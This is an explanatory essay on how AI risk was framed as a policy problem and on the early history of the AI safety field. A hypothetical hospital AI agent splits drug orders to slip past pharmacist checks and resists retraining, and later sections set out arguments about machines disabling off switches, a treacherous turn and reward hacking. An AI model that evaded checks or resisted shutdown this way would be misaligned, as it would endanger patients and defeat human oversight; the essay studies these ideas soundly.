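# How AI risk was defined as a policy problem, and who defined it

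## How a state of affairs becomes a policy problem

AI risk is a general name for the harms that artificial intelligence causes or might cause. Researchers, companies, campaigners and officials have urged governments to take up the subject since the mid-2010s, but they disagree about what kind of problem it is. Some describe machines that escape human control. Others describe a benefits office that cuts off a family because of a computer's score, a foreign army with better software, or a regulator with no power to inspect the systems in its own field. Each description implies a different culprit and usually a different law.

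Political scientists had studied disagreements of this kind long before AI, on issues such as nuclear power and drink-driving. Many start from the distinction between conditions and problems that the American political scientist John Kingdon drew in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon observed that people put up with many unpleasant conditions, and that a condition becomes a problem only when they come to believe that somebody should do something about it. Problem definition is the process by which people come to see a state of affairs as a particular kind of problem that government should act on. Agenda-setting is the competition over which problems and solutions get serious attention from officials.

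### Four framings of AI risk

A framing is a way of presenting what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame and what should be done. Four framings of AI risk recur in the debate.

Under the safety framing, the main danger is that capable AI systems act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot correct, with consequences that could include human extinction. Under the ethics framing, it is the harm that systems already in use do to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions nobody can contest. Under the governance framing, the main problem is that the rules, agencies or coordination AI needs are missing, or that the existing ones don't suit it. Under the security framing, the danger is that a rival state gains the lead in AI, or that attackers use it for weapons, cyberattacks or crime. Fear of losing an AI race to another country, usually China, is a large enough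 part of the security framing to be named separately, as the competition framing.

The four framings overlap. If a chatbot helps someone make a poison, that person's purpose makes it a security matter, and the failure of the chatbot's safeguards makes it a safety matter. The governance framing overlaps with the other three, since nearly everyone who worries about AI also wants some rule or agency. It is distinct only where the main problem is a missing institution. The labels apply to arguments rather than people, and one speech can contain three of them. They also don't depend on the speaker's wording. A minister who promises "AI safety" may be thinking of biased hiring software, which belongs under the ethics framing.

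### A worked example

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, read patients' charts and order their drugs. Over nine days, the agent orders too much of a blood thinner for 31 patients, and four of them die. An inquiry then establishes the following.

Someone used a supplier's stolen password to change one entry in the agent's dosing table. Pharmacists check every order above a fixed dose by hand, but the agent's developers had trained it to get prescriptions filled quickly, and it had started splitting large orders in two so that neither half reached the limit. An engineer had noticed this and tried to train it out, without success. The agent calculates an individual dose when it has a patient's weight and kidney tests, and otherwise uses the table. The patients without these records were mostly poor people and recent immigrants. Nobody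 had told them that a machine chose their doses, and those who noticed bruises had nowhere to complain. Neither regulator had examined the agent, because the agency that approves medical devices thought it was office software and the hospital inspectorate thought it was a medical device. Two other hospitals had seen the order-splitting months earlier but had no duty to tell anyone.

The four patients would probably have lived if any one of these had been absent: the altered entry, the split orders, the thin records or the gap between the regulators. More investigation will therefore not settle which of them was "the" cause, so somebody has to choose, and that choice affects much else.

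| Framing | Cause | Responsible party | Expert called in | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The agent evaded a check, and its makers could not correct it | The developer | Researchers who test AI systems for unintended behaviour | Tests before release; no unsupervised orders until the developer can show control |
| Ethics | The hospital used a tool that worked worst for patients with the least power to object | The hospital, and the company that sold the tool | Researchers on discrimination, civil rights lawyers, patients' groups | Audits by patient group, notice to patients, a right to a human decision, compensation |
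| Governance | No agency had the duty to approve the agent or to collect warnings | The legislature and the two regulators | Specialists in regulation and administrative law | One competent agency; compulsory reporting of incidents |
| Security | An intruder tampered with the dosing table | The intruder, and the supplier who lost the password | Cybersecurity specialists, police, intelligence services | Tighter access, prosecution, a ban on suspect suppliers |

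Some of these remedies support each other. Requiring a doctor to approve every dose would satisfy the patients' groups and would also catch the split orders. Other remedies conflict. Security specialists may want to keep the weakness secret until every hospital has fixed it, whereas a reporting law would require hospitals to record and disclose it. If the intrusion is traced to a rival state, some officials will adopt the competition framing and conclude that the country needs better agents of its own sooner, which is close to the opposite of what the safety specialists are asking for. Some remedies also leave other problems unsolved, since a hospital that only changes its passwords will still have an agent that evades pharmacists.

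### What a frame includes and leaves out

The table's columns for cause, responsibility and remedy follow the communication scholar Robert Entman's account of framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice, understand and remember. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Journalists presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its source, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not do all four. An open letter that warns of a danger and proposes nothing still contains a frame, but leaves others to suggest a remedy.

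Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show that wording can change people's choices. Their subjects read that a disease was about to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72 percent of subjects. Other subjects read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent of them chose the first when told that 400 people would die under it.

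That is a very large effect, but it was found among people who were given one description of an unfamiliar question and had no stake in the answer. Officials who deal with AI hear several descriptions from people paid to supply them. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience, because readers bring their own beliefs. Someone with strong views on civil liberties may reject compulsory AIDS tests even if a pollster mentions only public health.

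What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or to try sanctions first and probably attack later. Almost none of them argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists did not regard negotiation as news, so few people supported it, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up. Entman argues that this cycle kept negotiation out of the debate without anyone having to refute it.

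### Causal stories

Much of the fight over a problem is about its cause. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted possible causes into four types, according to whether somebody directed the action and whether somebody intended the result. *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Stone, 2022; first published in 1989) connects these types with the way issues reach government.

| | Intended result | Unintended result |
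|---|---|---|
| Somebody directed the action | Intentional: a person or group knowingly did harm | Inadvertent: a well-meant or careless act had side effects |
| Nobody directed the action at the time | Mechanical: a machine, or a person acting like one, carried out what others had laid down | Accidental: nature, fate or luck |

*Developing Causal Stories*, an open textbook chapter, gives examples of four types of causal story. Floods are accidental. Cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm are an example of the intentional type. The American school law of 2001, No Child Left Behind, is an example of the inadvertent type, because lawmakers wanted to close achievement gaps and teachers responded by teaching to the test. The mechanical example is the false missile alert of 2018 in Hawaii. A person sent the alert by mistake, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system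 for the delay in correcting it. The Hawaiian case shows why the choice of story is political. People accused of causing harm do better if the public accepts a story about luck or machinery, while people who want reform need to show that somebody could have acted otherwise.

The security framing fits the table best. An attacker who tampers with a dosing table directs the action and wants the result, so the cause is intentional and the natural response is to catch or deter attackers. The competition framing fits less well, because the harm is falling behind. The rival state intends to get ahead, but one can equally blame one's own government for being slow, which is an inadvertent cause.

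Arguments within the ethics framing fall into three cells. A developer who never checked how a tool works for poor patients did harm inadvertently. If the company knew and sold it anyway, the harm counts as intentional, as in the story told about cigarette makers. A clerk who applies a computer's score without looking at the person being scored belongs in the mechanical cell, which covers both machines and people who carry out a rule. An older pattern of discrimination that reaches the software through decades of records is harder to place because no one in particular acted.

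The safety framing fits Stone's table worst. A mechanical cause in Stone's sense is a thing with no will of its own that produces what people designed it to produce, while the fear here is of a machine that produces something else. From the developer's side, the harm is inadvertent. But people who hold the safety framing often describe an advanced system as pursuing a goal, which would make the machine itself the author of an intentional harm, and the table has no cell for an author whom nobody can sue or shame. It also has no cell for recklessness. Critics who accuse AI companies of building systems they themselves consider dangerous allege something between "intended" and "unintended". The difference affects the choice of remedy, since an inadvertent cause calls for research and testing, while a reckless one calls for liability or a ban.

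The governance framing attributes AI risk to failures to act. Such neglect can be classed as an inadvertent cause, as with the two regulators in the hospital case. The framing's political weakness is that it spreads blame across many offices, leaving no single culprit.

### Who gets to define the problem

The remaining column of the hospital table, the expert called in, comes from the sociologist Joseph Gusfield. His *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drink-driving in the United States, uses the term "ownership" for the recognised authority to say what a public problem is and who should deal with it. A road death has many causes, including the driver's drinking, the design of the car and the lack of a late bus. American institutions had settled on the drinking driver, so the remedies were arrests, suspended licences and campaigns about personal responsibility. Engineers and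 transport planners had remedies too, but they didn't own the problem. Gusfield also noticed that some groups work to avoid owning a problem, though the two regulators in the hospital case avoided it without effort.

Ownership of a problem changes hands when new people join the dispute over it. E. E. Schattschneider built a general account of politics on this observation in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. He argued that if Harry steps into a fight between Tom and Dick, the fight changes no matter what Harry does, because a different number of contestants always changes the balance of forces. Whoever is winning a private dispute wants to keep it private, and the loser has reason to appeal to public authority. Ideas such as privacy, localism and free enterprise help to confine a conflict, while equality,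 justice and free speech help to spread it. One of the surest ways to stop a conflict from growing is to give no public body the power to deal with it.

In the hospital case, the hospital offers the relatives of the dead money in return for their silence. If they accept, the matter is settled and does not become a policy problem. If they go to a newspaper, they gain allies but lose control over what the argument is about. Patients' groups join in, then AI researchers, then a legislator on the defence committee, and within a month the argument may be about China instead of the deaths.

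Schattschneider thought that a larger conflict that draws away public attention does more damage to anyone trying to raise an issue than a direct reply from opponents. In 1957 the strongest rival for attention was nationalism. Campaigners against biased software may likewise be hurt less by people who deny the bias than by people who want to talk about war or extinction. This remains a hypothesis, because whether one concern about AI displaces another depends on how scarce attention is, which has to be measured. Schattschneider offered his scheme as a way of looking at politics, and said that a point of view cannot be proved. His sentence "The definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power" is better remembered than most of the address.

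Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, added the institutions that make decisions. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they defined a policy image as the common understanding of an issue, part fact and part feeling, and a venue as an institution with authority to decide about the issue. Civilian nuclear power in the United States began with an image of cheap, modern energy, and a small circle of sympathetic officials and legislators oversaw it. Opponents promoted an image of danger and took it to courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress, where people were more willing to listen. Each new venue gave the image of danger more publicity, and the publicity brought in more venues. On their account, policy can stay the same for decades and then change quickly.

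Everyone in the hospital dispute can make the same move. A court can award compensation but is unlikely to redesign drug safety, a health committee can set up a reporting system, and a defence committee can ban foreign suppliers. Advocates know that when they choose among these venues, they also choose the framing. It is less certain how much the theory explains. Shockley, in a paper for policy scholars, asks whether it identifies the causes of change or only supplies a vocabulary for analysing it. The distinction matters for the history of a single issue, since a change of image and a change of venue often happen together and it is hard to tell which caused the other.

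### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. The idea comes from international relations, where Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in 1998. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to American texts about AI and sets out its parts. A speaker with some authority tells an audience that the survival of something they value is under threat, that time is short, and that ordinary rules must give way. The thing to protect may be a state, a group or humanity as a whole. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains permission for measures such as secrecy. The claim must be persuasive but need not be true, and a false one can serve a government that wants authoritarian powers.

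Much talk about danger is milder than this. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a logic of threat, which involves an adversary and an emergency, from a logic of risk, where the harm is diffuse and in the future, and the response is to take precautions and build in safety margins. Both differ from ordinary politics, where officials weigh competing goods and compromise.

Securitization is different from the security framing. A hospital that asks for a larger budget to protect its passwords uses the security framing without securitizing. A scientist who says that AI may end humanity, and that governments must therefore halt it at once by whatever means, is securitizing, even though the feared cause is a system that nobody controls and the framing is one of safety. The safety and security framings overlap most in claims like this, but they can also support different policies. The sense of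 emergency favours cooperation between states if the aim is to protect humanity, but favours getting ahead of other states if the aim is to protect the nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that such rivalry can undermine the coordination a global danger requires.

### Three streams and a window

Kingdon attributed an issue's reaching the agenda in one year and not another to three things that develop side by side in government, each at its own pace. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) summarizes them before applying Kingdon's scheme to US documents on AI.

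In the problem stream, officials may learn that something is wrong from indicators, such as a yearly count of dosing errors, from complaints about existing programmes, or from a focusing event. A focusing event is a sudden occurrence, such as the four deaths, that draws attention to a problem. In the policy stream, specialists in ministries, universities and interest groups work on proposed solutions for years, mostly out of sight, in what Kingdon called a "primeval soup". Proposals last if they look workable and affordable and don't offend the values of the people who would have to adopt them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the campaigns of interest groups and who holds office.

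A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and political willingness coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They spend time, money or reputation to attach a solution they favour to a problem. Suppose a plan for compulsory incident reports has sat unused in the health ministry for four years when patients die. A new government wants to look competent, and an official who wrote the plan takes it to the minister's office. If the same deaths had happened two years earlier, under a government elected to cut regulation, the plan would have remained unused.

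The framework describes such episodes well but is poor at predicting them, because a policy window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed than beforehand. A historian who infers an open window whenever a law passed, and a closed one whenever it failed, has explained less than it seems.

A solution can also come before the problem. Kingdon drew on a theory of organisations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen (1972), in which people who already favour a solution look for problems it could solve. His example is urban mass transit. Its advocates first presented federal money for buses and trains as a cure for traffic jams, then as a cure for air pollution when that became a prominent concern, and then as a way to save fuel during the energy shortages of the 1970s.

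Some of the people who propose remedies after the hospital deaths already wanted those remedies for other reasons. An auditing firm wants compulsory audits. An official who has argued for years that the state should license large computing centres now argues that licences would protect patients. A domestic manufacturer wants the government to keep foreign software out. It helps to ask whether the remedy is older than the problem and whether it would have prevented this particular harm. A licence for computing centres would have done nothing about a stolen password or two idle regulators. But people can propose an old remedy sincerely, and it may also help with the new problem. Trains both relieve traffic and save fuel, and some instruments for AI may likewise address several dangers. This matters when tracing influence, because a group that seems to be promoting a framing may care mainly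 about the instrument, and may drop the framing when another supports the instrument better.

### Evidence that someone shaped a framing

Claims about influence are common in disputes over AI, but most have less evidence behind them than they appear to. The kinds of evidence below are listed from weak to strong.

1. Taking part. The group answered a consultation, signed a letter or spoke at a hearing. This shows that it tried.
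2. Having access. Officials met the group, hired its staff or gave it a seat where people drafted the text. They could hear its case, though they may have invited it because they agreed with it already.
3. Speaking first. Dated documents show that the group used the framing before officials did. Both may still have taken it from a third party, or from the same event.
4. Having its wording or remedy adopted. A distinctive phrase, number or design from the group's proposal turns up in the official text. The word "trustworthy" proves nothing, since everyone uses it, but an odd numerical threshold is hard to explain by coincidence.
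5. A credible account of what would have happened otherwise. Earlier drafts, a similar country where the group was absent, or testimony from officials with no reason to flatter it indicate that the result would have been different without it.

Suppose a patients' group wants a rule that a named doctor must confirm every dose an AI agent orders. It testifies after the deaths and meets the minister, having published the demand two years before, and the new law repeats its sentence word for word. This is evidence of the fourth kind, and many accounts would credit the group with the law. But then someone finds a ministry draft, written before the group's first publication, that contains the same rule in different words. The group probably supplied the law's wording, but it is now doubtful that the country has the rule because of the group.

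A group can have influence at a later step without going through the earlier ones. An adviser, for example, can supply the wording of a law and never appear at a hearing. Testimony about influence also needs discounting at every step. An organisation that lives on donations has reason to overstate its success, as do opponents who want to raise an alarm, and officials prefer to have thought of things themselves. The hardest influence to document is the kind Schattschneider considered so effective, which is keeping a conflict private. If the hospital's offer of money in return for silence succeeds, there is no hearing, draft or law in which to look for anybody's words.

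## The fear of losing control of machines becomes a research field, 1960 to 2016

In December 1959 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago on what automation might do to the people who relied on it. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The journal *Science* published the lecture as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). It contains much of what later became the safety framing, although no field yet existed to study these ideas.

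Wiener disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Checkers programs already adjusted their strategy by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who wrote them. A programmer who loses to the program cannot foresee its moves. If the machine is also fast, people may not understand what it is doing until it is too late to stop it.

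Wiener also argued that a machine could do harm by pursuing the purpose it was given. A factory programmed to maximise bottle output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wants. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to train on war games, and might win by the games' scoring rules while destroying the country it served. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere in time, they need to be certain beforehand that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

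The machines in Wiener's essay do harm because they follow instructions literally and act quickly. Wiener also makes a comparison with slavery, in which a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient but cannot fully have both. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces today's concern with extinction to this essay and reads it as a warning that capable machines may seek to reverse human control. The slavery passage supports that reading, but most of the essay's argument doesn't depend on machines seeking to do this. It is also unclear how much Wiener influenced the later field. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that later became one of the field's meeting places, wrote in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* of being struck by the overlap, which sounds more like discovering a forgotten predecessor than acknowledging a known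 influence.

### The intelligence explosion

One clear source of the fear is I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking and whom later writers often quote. In his 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

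Whether the explosion happens depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If every generation is 50 percent more capable than the one before, the tenth redesign is about 58 times as capable as the original. If the gain halves each time, from 50 percent to 25 to 12.5, capability never reaches two and a half times the original. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky started from Good's paragraph and treated the size of these gains as an open problem.

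Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring such a machine about sooner. Within a few years he came to believe that it would probably be a disaster unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute took up that problem, and in 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The problem was urgent because, by Good's argument, an intelligence explosion might allow only one attempt, whereas if Wiener's factory owner went bankrupt, the next owner could learn from his mistake.

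### Why a machine might resist correction

An owner who sees the bottles piling up can normally switch the machine off. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable machine would tend to stop its owner from doing so, whatever its goal.

Suppose the bottle machine makes 1,000 bottles a day, and its program chooses whichever plan yields the most bottles in a year. The program predicts that the owner will switch the machine off after 180 days. Allowing this yields 180,000 bottles. Spending one day disabling the switch and the rest of the year making bottles yields 364,000, so the program chooses that plan. The calculation involves no fear or malice. The program would also stop the owner from changing its goal to "bottles that customers will buy", because it rates that plan, too, by the number of bottles. More money, more materials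 and a better program would also increase the number of bottles.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "instrumental convergence" for Omohundro's pattern, in which very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, making the bottle machine cleverer would not make it see the bottles as pointless. The book also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, because that serves its goal, and stops once nobody can correct it. Tests passed while the machine was weak would then prove little about how it would behave later.

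The argument that a machine would resist being switched off assumes that it plans far ahead, can predict its owner, has the means to interfere, and treats its goal as settled. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley questioned the last assumption in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose the machine is considering a night shift that has a 60 percent chance of gaining the owner $10,000 and a 40 percent chance of costing $20,000. Starting the shift without asking is worth minus $2,000 on average, and shutting down is worth nothing. Proposing the shift and leaving the switch alone is worth $6,000 on average, because the owner will stop it in the bad case. A machine that is unsure what its owner wants therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. That reason weakens if the owner judges badly and disappears once the machine is certain what the owner wants.

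Most AI researchers ignored the discussion. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe".

### Who paid for the early work

The first money came from a few technology investors, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute near Boston in 2014. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

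| Date | Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2006 | Peter Thiel and his foundation | Singularity Institute, later MIRI | Over $1 million in all |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute, for the same grants | $1.2 million |
| December 2015 | Musk, Thiel and others | OpenAI | $1 billion pledged, much of it never paid |
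| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |

These sums are small, except for OpenAI's. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer, a publication it also funds, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on the subject since January 2024 at more than $205 million.

Open Philanthropy belonged to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The movement started in the late 2000s with a focus on global poverty, and at first favoured mosquito nets and deworming pills. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, studied its move towards AI, partly through some 60 interviews in California and England. Effective altruists rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness.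 AI risk ranked high on neglectedness because hardly anyone worked on it, and extremely high on importance once future people were counted. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the Earth could support 10 million billion future lives, cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

No one knew how tractable the problem was, and the calculation made some members uneasy. One told Taillandier and colleagues that such expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and advised against giving it money. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the risk and was leading Open Philanthropy into the field. Outside critics say the movement abandoned its commitment to evidence when it turned to AI. Taillandier and colleagues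 see a dispute that the movement never settled, and their interpretation fits Karnofsky's case better.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute brought the people who worried about superintelligence together with academic and corporate AI researchers at a private conference in San Juan. Thousands of people, including leading figures in the field, signed the open letter that followed. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached list of research topics included unemployment, privacy, liability for driverless cars, and the control of superintelligent machines.

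The breadth of that list made the letter easy to sign, but a signature didn't necessarily mean agreement with *Superintelligence*. A researcher could sign simply because they wanted reliable driverless cars. Still, the letter made the subject respectable, and Musk's donation, announced within days, funded research on it. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and 37 shared about $7 million that summer.

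### From philosophy to engineering

Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two of its six authors, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper discussed accidents with ordinary machine learning, using an office cleaning robot as its running example. It set superintelligence aside, arguing that extreme scenarios invite imprecise speculation.

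| Problem | What the robot might do | A possible approach |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is quicker | Penalise changes to the surroundings |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera, if it earns points for seeing no mess | Make the reward harder to tamper with |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot ask about every object | Learn from a small number of human judgements |
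| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Practise in simulation |
| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor | Detect unfamiliar conditions and ask for help |

The vase example shows how this changed the work. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses a tenth of a point for every second it moves. The route through the vase takes 20 seconds and scores 8, while the route around it takes 25 seconds and scores 7.5, so the robot breaks the vase. If the robot also loses 2 points for every lasting change to the room, the delivered box counts as one change and the broken vase as another. The scores become 4 and 5.5, and the robot goes around. At 8 points per change, however, it does best by standing still. Wiener's question about purposes has become a question of how large to make the penalty and what to count as a change, which a graduate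 student can test in an experiment.

In December 2016 OpenAI described a real example of reward hacking by a program that had learned a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race.

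*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems* with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. This let researchers publish in ordinary venues, compare results, and take part without holding any view about extinction. But the agenda left out the possibility that had frightened people, a machine that predicts its owner's reaction and conceals its plans. It was far from certain that methods for stopping a robot from breaking a vase would work on such a machine.

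The paper also narrowed the subject by naming fairness, privacy, abuse and policy as neighbouring topics and leaving them to others. None of its five problems concerns who decided to buy the robot or what happened to the cleaners. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) criticises the field for examining society at length only where humanity's survival was at stake. Separating the neighbouring topics from the five problems was somewhat arbitrary even on technical grounds, because a medical program that fails on patients unlike those in its training data is a case of distributional shift and may well also be a case of discrimination.

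### What counts as safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) later argued in *What Is AI Safety?* that the line should be dropped. They compare three definitions of AI safety. The first, which they favour, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The second limits AI safety to catastrophes from future systems, and the third limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They find that researchers often profess the first definition but act on the second.

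They favor the broad definition partly because a narrower one hides what different harms have in common. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for a bomb for the same reason, namely the text it learned from. The engineering definition also oddly excludes Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, on which much of the field rests. Their other reasons are practical. A narrow definition excludes some projects and experts before anyone has judged their merits, and lets companies advertise their concern for safety while resisting useful regulation.

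The practical argument is partly circular. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suppose that under the broad definition people would choose projects by how much harm they prevent. Nobody can measure that for a catastrophe that has not happened, and a funder who wants results may keep choosing the harms that are easiest to count. They reply that work on catastrophe would still be chosen if it deserved to be, though they suspect it would not. Anyone who suspects the opposite has a reason to keep a separate field. Even the broad definition omits questions about power and legitimacy that are central to the ethics framing. No definition follows from the technology itself, and each leads governments to consult different people when they ask for experts on AI safety.

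### How the field formed, and the charge of insularity

The fullest study of these people is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. It treats them as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The five researchers examined the community's own forums, publications and contests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography. A summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked on it, lists four channels through which the community sustains itself.

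1. Online community and career advice. A student might come across *Superintelligence*, join a forum, and take a job that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service founded in 2011, recommends.
2. Forecasting. Estimates of when powerful AI will arrive give the work a deadline.
3. Research papers, which turn the shared concern into technical results.
4. Prize competitions, which pay outsiders to work on the community's questions. Most came after 2016, though the grants of 2015 did a similar job.

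Forecasting shows how the channels can reinforce each other. In a survey of experts that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, the typical respondent saw an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by the 2040s. Of the 170 people who answered, 115 had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, and so already took the subject seriously. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 29 replied.

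The study has limits as a history. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the field's sudden wealth in 2022 had prompted the study, at a time when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field money. It therefore describes a richer community than the one of 2015. It also largely leaves out other communities, so it can show that AI safety researchers share friends, funders and assumptions, but not that they do so more than economists or particle physicists.

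The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a harsher account, which *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates. They trace the field back to eugenics through transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technology. The link with transhumanism is clear, since Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. This history may help explain why the field's founders wrote so much about the far future and so little about welfare offices, but it doesn't show whether a machine would disable its own off switch.

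People in the field tend to admit that it is closed and defend the reasons. They built their own institutions when universities showed little interest, and academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Krueger has collected less flattering reasons from colleagues for avoiding academic venues, including that they don't know how to write such papers and that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, denies that the field is closed, pointing to members from many countries and professions. But he counts people who share some of the concerns and never joined, which makes almost any community look open.

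### Research first, legislation later

Until 2016, nearly all the proposed remedies were research, recruitment and persuasion. The last chapter of *Superintelligence* recommends better strategic analysis and a larger group of capable, well-funded people to work on the problem. The 2015 letter called for research. *AI safety undervalues founders*, written from inside the field, traces the field's preference for research to the academics and programmers who started it, and to a culture that valued original ideas above organising people.

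To persuade developers, the people warning about AI had to stay close to them. Thiel and Tallinn both invested in the AI company DeepMind, whose founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI's founders presented their laboratory as a safer place to develop powerful AI. In the conversation with Hendrix, Torres holds the people who warned of superintelligence largely responsible for the race to build it. Several founders of AI companies came from these circles or credit them, but it is much harder to show that nobody would have built the same companies without their influence.

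The framing gave legislators little to work with, because the supposed danger came from machines that did not exist and its cause was a design problem nobody had solved. If a law in 2015 had required superintelligent machines to be controllable, no company could have complied, and inspectors would have had no way to test compliance.

Some people did consider legislation, though. Musk said in October 2014 that AI might need national or international oversight. In 2016 Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, proposed that an agency certify AI systems and that makers of uncertified ones face strict liability. The Future of Life Institute published a second open letter in July 2015, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The institute could specify what kind of weapon to prohibit and cite earlier treaties, but it had no equivalent target or precedent for superintelligence. Its allies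 began to pay for policy staff in Washington only later.

In an October 2016 report on the future of AI, the White House considered long-term concerns about superintelligent machines and concluded that they "should have little impact on current policy".

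## Evidence of biased systems creates the ethics framing, 2016 to 2020

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, helped to organise the four public workshops that preceded the White House report. In the week the report came out, they published a complaint in *Nature* about what they called a blind spot. Hospitals, courts and lenders were already using AI, they wrote, but researchers had no agreed way to measure its effects on people over time.

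Their evidence was a few unconnected cases. Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25 percent more likely to bring up ads for criminal-record checks. Google's image software had labelled an African American couple as gorillas. In Chicago, a computer-generated list of people likely to be involved in shootings had led police to target those people more, without reducing crime.

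Crawford and Calo considered the usual responses inadequate. Companies fixed problems that had embarrassed them, designers who consulted future users assumed that someone would build the system, and public debate focused on thought experiments about superintelligence or a driverless car that must choose whom to hit. Crawford and Calo proposed studying a system's effects on everyone it touched, beginning with the origin of its data. In one hospital study, software that predicted complications from pneumonia advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Because the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the software classified them as low-risk.

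They also argued that fears about future machines were distracting researchers from harms like these, but they did not try to measure the distraction.

### The COMPAS score

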